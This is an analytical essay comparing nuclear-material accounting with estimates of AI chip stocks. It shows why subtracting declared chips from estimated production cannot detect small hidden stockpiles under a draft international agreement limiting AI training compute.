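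The claim is much weaker for domestic chips, and it gets weaker each year. Foreign companies had records of much of the memory and probably most of the processor dies in the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025. In 2026 they may have made the memory for only about a third of the chips. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, CXMT, China's main memory maker, will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. A military data centre could then use only chips whose main parts no foreign company had handled.

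This is a serious problem for the draft agreement because the United States and China would lead the coalition together. In addition to purchase records, the draft calls for intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. But it would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e (about 20 of Huawei's 910Cs) together outside a monitored site, and the satellites that can help find a campus like Horinger can't help find a few servers in an office basement.

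Estimating a national chip programme from outside is similar in many ways to estimating a secret reactor programme. In both cases analysts look at imported equipment, watch buildings from above and measure heat, and their estimates can vary widely. The highest US estimate of North Korea's plutonium was about 1.7 times the lowest. The highest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output is four times the lowest, though the gap shrinks to 15% if the Commerce Department was counting something narrower.

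Heat is much better evidence of plutonium production than of chip production. A reactor that gives off 170 megawatts for 300 days makes about 51 kg of plutonium, subject to a correction for its design. The heat from Horinger comes from using chips, not making them, and the number of chips it implies depends on the chip model. But chips are harder to hide than plutonium in one respect, because they give off heat whenever they run, while plutonium can sit unnoticed in a vault for decades.

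The similarity ends if the state later lets inspectors in. They could check outside estimates of fissile material production against a reactor's graphite, but to check estimates of SMIC's chip output they would have to rely mostly on the company's own files.

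## How accurate is each reconstruction, and how accurate would it have to be?

In the estimates that Wood and colleagues compiled in 2014, the United States and Russia had almost the same amount of HEU, about 741 and 737 tonnes. The American figure came with a discrepancy of 3.2 tonnes and the Russian one with an uncertainty of 120 tonnes. A discrepancy and an uncertainty measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the American figure was nearly forty times more accurate.

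The 120 tonnes is how far the Russian estimate might be from the truth. The 3.2 tonnes is an inventory difference, which can be small by luck. If the records overstated production and use by 50 tonnes each, the errors would cancel. The US government published its HEU production to five significant figures but did not state how accurate those figures were.

Epoch AI gives most of its chip estimates as 90% intervals, while Wood and colleagues say that uncertainties such as the Russian ones are usually standard errors. If errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard error of the estimate about two-thirds of the time, and a 90% interval extends about 1.65 standard errors in each direction. An uncertainty of ±8 tonnes for Russian plutonium would then be about ±13 tonnes as a 90% interval. The conversion is rough because few national estimates rest on a formal statistical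 analysis.

The table keeps the three measures apart. The nuclear figures describe stocks in about 2012.

| Estimate | Central figure | Kind of error | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian plutonium, estimated from outside | 128 tonnes | Probably a standard error | ±8 tonnes (6%) |
| Russian HEU, estimated from outside | 737 tonnes | Probably a standard error | ±120 tonnes (16%) |
| Chinese plutonium, estimated from outside | 1.8 tonnes | Probably a standard error | ±0.5 tonnes (28%) |
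| Russian plutonium output, if inspectors sampled every reactor | 145 tonnes | Projected standard error | ±1.5 tonnes (1%) |
| US plutonium | 95.4 tonnes | Inventory difference | 2.4 tonnes (2.5%) |
| US HEU | 741 tonnes | Inventory difference | 3.2 tonnes (0.4%) |
| Nvidia Hopper chips, last quarter of 2024 | 681,000 | 90% interval | 580,000–797,000 (−15% to +17%) |
| Google TPU v7 chips, third quarter of 2025 | 51,000 | 90% interval | 24,000–78,000 (±53%) |

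Percentages can mislead too. The estimate for Russian plutonium looks far better than the one for Chinese plutonium in percentage terms, but its uncertainty is 8 tonnes, or 1,000 significant quantities, compared with half a tonne, or about 60, for China. The uncertainty in Russian HEU is larger than all the HEU ever made outside Russia and the United States, and amounts to over 4,000 significant quantities if the material is weapons-grade.

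The stated margins can be wrong. Most earlier estimates of China's plutonium production ranged from 2.1 to 6.6 tonnes, but Wood and colleagues adopted a newer estimate of 2 tonnes, give or take half a tonne, so most of the earlier range lies above the new one. Similarly, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's chips by almost half when Amazon published a figure.

### What is the error in the world total?

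Epoch AI's table of chip sales gives an interval for most entries but none for their sum. The entries from January 2022 to September 2025 add up to 15.0 million H100e, excluding Amazon's chips, which have no intervals. If the errors all ran in the same direction, the total could be anywhere from 12.2 million to 18.4 million. If the errors were unrelated, many would cancel, and the range would shrink to about 14.5–15.6 million.

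The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. One mistaken price affects the estimate for every Hopper chip sold that year, so those errors are correlated, but there is little reason to expect errors in Google's costs to be correlated with errors in Huawei's output. Converted to standard errors, the two ranges are about 13% and 2% of the total. Neither accounts for the smaller chip programmes that Epoch AI leaves out, or for mistakes in the method. A standard error of 10% is therefore a reasonable, slightly cautious assumption.

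### Why subtraction can't find a small hidden stock

Suppose inspectors estimate that companies have made 20 million H100e, with a standard error of 10%. They then visit every declared data centre and count 19.9 million, with no mistakes and no scrapped chips to allow for. The sum is:

**20 million − 19.9 million = 100,000, give or take 2 million**

The error is twenty times the apparent hidden stock, so even if no chips were hidden, inspectors would find a gap of 100,000 chips or more almost half the time.

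They could decide to raise the alarm only when the gap is large. If they accept a 5% chance of accusing an honest state, they should set the alarm at 1.65 standard errors, or 3.3 million H100e. But a state that hid exactly 3.3 million would set it off only half the time, since the estimate is as likely to come out low as high. For a 95% chance of detection, the hidden stock has to be another 1.65 standard errors larger:

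**smallest stock reliably detected ≈ 3.3 × standard error**

Inspectors can detect a hidden stock only if it is at least about 3.3 times the error in the estimated total. With a 10% error in a world total of 20 million H100e, the smallest detectable stock is 6.6 million H100e, a third of the total. The same rule applied to Russian plutonium gives about 26 tonnes, or 3,300 significant quantities. To detect 100,000 hidden H100e, inspectors would need to know the world total to within about 30,000, or 0.15%.

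Checking one country at a time makes the error smaller, but not small enough. If a country has 2 million H100e and the estimate is still off by 10%, the error is 200,000 H100e, twice the stock that inspectors are looking for. They would also have to allow for errors in the country's import and export figures.

Estimates based on revenue are nowhere near accurate enough. A full list of chips could be accurate enough, but inspectors couldn't tell from the list, or from a random sample of it, how many chips were never on it.

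### When do errors add up, and when do they cancel?

The example assumed a perfect count of declared chips. If that count also has an error, and the two errors are unrelated, they combine like this:

**error in the difference = √(error in production² + error in count²)**

Errors of 2 million and 500,000 combine to about 2.06 million. A perfect count would remove only the smaller error, which would barely improve the answer.

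Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, estimated how much enrichment work Russia's plants had done and how much of it went into HEU. The uncertainty in these estimates is equivalent to about 110 tonnes of HEU. Uncertainty about the uranium-235 left in the tails is equivalent to 40 tonnes, but the combined error is only about 120. Measuring the tails perfectly would therefore reduce the uncertainty by at most about 10 tonnes. Wood and colleagues conclude that better estimates of total enrichment work would help far more. They also argue that there is little point in tracking plutonium disposal to the gram while much larger uncertainties remain elsewhere.

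Combining many estimates can reduce the percentage error. Wood and colleagues calculated how accurate the graphite method would be for Russia's plutonium production reactors, assuming an error of about 3.2% for each of 13 reactors. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the error in the total would be 1%, or about 1.5 tonnes.

The assumption that errors at different reactors are independent may be too generous. The 3.2% combines a 2.55% error in the graphite method with a 2% error in the estimate of plutonium lost in reprocessing. Reactors at the same site would normally share a reprocessing plant, so a wrong assumption about losses would affect all of them. If the 2% error went in the same direction for every reactor in the country, the error in the total would be about 3.1 tonnes. Even the lower figure is about 180 significant quantities, so the best-developed method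 in nuclear archaeology still couldn't rule out a sizeable secret arsenal.

Errors can also cancel in the subtraction when both totals come from the same source, so a small gap between them is reassuring only if their sources differ. Suppose inspectors use Nvidia's sales records both to estimate production and to work out where the chips are. If the records accidentally list 500,000 chips twice, the mistake inflates both totals and doesn't change the difference. If Nvidia has secretly left out 100,000 chips, they are missing from both totals, and the difference doesn't reveal them.

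### How long do old errors matter?

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a tonne made in 1945 has lost only about 2 kg to decay. If officials failed to record that tonne, the error is almost as large today.

The error in tonnes also stays the same when a government disposes of declared material. Podvig's uncertainty of 120 tonnes was about 10% of the 1,250 tonnes of HEU he estimated that Russia had produced. After the stock fell to 737 tonnes, the same uncertainty was 16% of what remained. If Russia disposed of another 600 tonnes, the estimate would be 137 tonnes, give or take 120, and nobody outside Russia could tell whether it had almost none left or enough for thousands of weapons.

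Wood and colleagues considered a similar case in which Russia gradually disposes of its weapons plutonium and has none left by 2050. Present estimates would leave the date when the plutonium actually ran out uncertain by more than a decade. If inspectors had applied the graphite method to every production reactor, the uncertainty would be about three years.

Chips typically last only three to six years by Epoch AI's estimate, and companies have been selling more of them every year, so old chips are a small part of the total. If sales have been growing at a steady rate for a long time, the calculation is:

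**share of all chips more than t years old = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)ᵗ**

Epoch AI estimates that sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, computing power sold more than two years ago makes up 1 ÷ 2.5², or 16%, of all that has ever been sold. An error in the sales figures for 2022 therefore has little effect on the cumulative total for 2026. If this growth continued, a complete record started today would, within three years, cover about 94% of all the computing power ever sold.

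That growth may not last. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The table shows how much the growth rate matters.

| Yearly growth in sales | More than 2 years old | More than 3 years old | More than 6 years old |
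|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 16% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5-fold | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| 1.1-fold | 83% | 75% | 56% |

The last two columns also show how many chips would be out of service if they all lasted exactly three years or exactly six. At 2.5-fold growth, between almost none and 6% would be, so Epoch AI can reasonably ignore retirements even though it calls the lifetime of AI hardware "a matter of controversy". At 1.1-fold growth, only 25% to 44% of all chips ever sold would still be working. Uncertainty about how long chips last would then cause more error than uncertainty about their price.

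This change would happen within a few years of a slowdown. Suppose annual sales grow 2.5-fold a year until they reach 10 million H100e, then level off. The share of cumulative sales more than two years old would rise from 16% at the start of the plateau to 45% after two years and 65% after four.

Rapid growth also makes a hidden stock of fixed size harder to find by subtraction. If the world total rises from 20 million to 50 million H100e and the error stays at 10% of the total, the error rises from 2 million to 5 million H100e. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100e goes from being 0.5% of the total to 0.2%, but it can still do as much computation as before. It may also become more dangerous before it wears out, because better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial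 Superintelligence* points out.

### What would count as a violation?

The accuracy inspectors need depends on what an agreement allows. An uncertainty of 8 tonnes of plutonium may not worry other governments much while Russia openly has thousands of warheads, but if every state had promised to give up its weapons, the same 8 tonnes could supply the largest arsenal in the world. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that the risk from unaccounted material grows as stockpiles approach zero.

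For chips, Baker describes a hypothetical agreement, which he stresses is not a policy suggestion. States would keep accounts of their cutting-edge AI chips, and inspectors would verify those accounts. Inspectors would look for attempts to send chips to undeclared places, keep them running there, or tamper with the design of chips at known sites. They would have at least three layers of defence against cheating. The attention to undeclared places follows from Baker's nuclear research, which found that an early IAEA system designed around declared plants repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

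Baker's agreement is meant to catch the diversion of many chips, not the loss of one. When he estimated how many inspections would be needed, he used examples of violations involving 10,000 or 100,000 chips for a year.

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a much lower limit of 16 H100e outside monitored sites. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could afford them. The draft would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

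These limits are fairly consistent with one another. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and developers might achieve half of that in practice. At that rate, someone with a permitted group of 16 H100s would need about a week to break the training rule at 10²² operations and about two years to break the stricter one at 10²⁴. By comparison, 10,000 H100s running for a year at the same rate would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the draft's upper limit.

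The next table applies the 3.3 rule to violations of different sizes. It gives the standard error that inspectors would need for a 95% chance of detection if they relied on subtraction alone.

| Hidden stock | Total stock | Standard error needed | As a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity | 128 tonnes | 2.4 kg | 0.002% |
| 96 kg of plutonium, enough for a dozen bombs | 128 tonnes | 29 kg | 0.02% |
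| 16 H100e | 20 million H100e | 5 H100e | 0.00002% |
| 10,000 H100e | 20 million H100e | 3,000 H100e | 0.015% |
| 100,000 H100e | 20 million H100e | 30,000 H100e | 0.15% |
| 1 million H100e | 20 million H100e | 300,000 H100e | 1.5% |

Neither kind of reconstruction comes close to the accuracy that most of these rows require. A national reconstruction of plutonium production can't detect one significant quantity, or even the dozen bombs that worried Fetter. A 10% error in the world total of AI chips is 125,000 times the draft's limit of 16 H100e, so inspectors would have to enforce that limit by finding the actual chips.

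### Why is there no significant quantity for chips?

One reason is that chips have no equivalent of the minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. A state with half that amount can't make the bomb by waiting longer, but a developer with half as many chips can often finish the same training run in twice the time, provided the chips have enough memory and can communicate quickly enough. A threshold number of chips would therefore have to state or assume a length of time.

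The number would also go out of date. The amount of plutonium in a simple bomb has changed little since the 1940s, but each improvement in algorithms lets a developer get the same result with fewer chips. A limit of 10,000 H100e that was safe when governments signed a treaty might be far too high five years later.

Governments would also have to agree on what they were trying to prevent. Most people would recognise a nuclear explosion as the outcome to avoid, and physicists can calculate how much fissile material one requires. An AI agreement might aim to stop a rival from training a more capable model, running many copies of an existing one, or doing research that leads to superintelligence. Each aim would require a different threshold, and perhaps a different unit from H100e.

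*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and that setting the thresholds too high would be a worse mistake than setting them too low. It therefore sets them low. Its ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that used roughly four times as many. The draft agreement lets governments change the thresholds during negotiations or after it takes effect.
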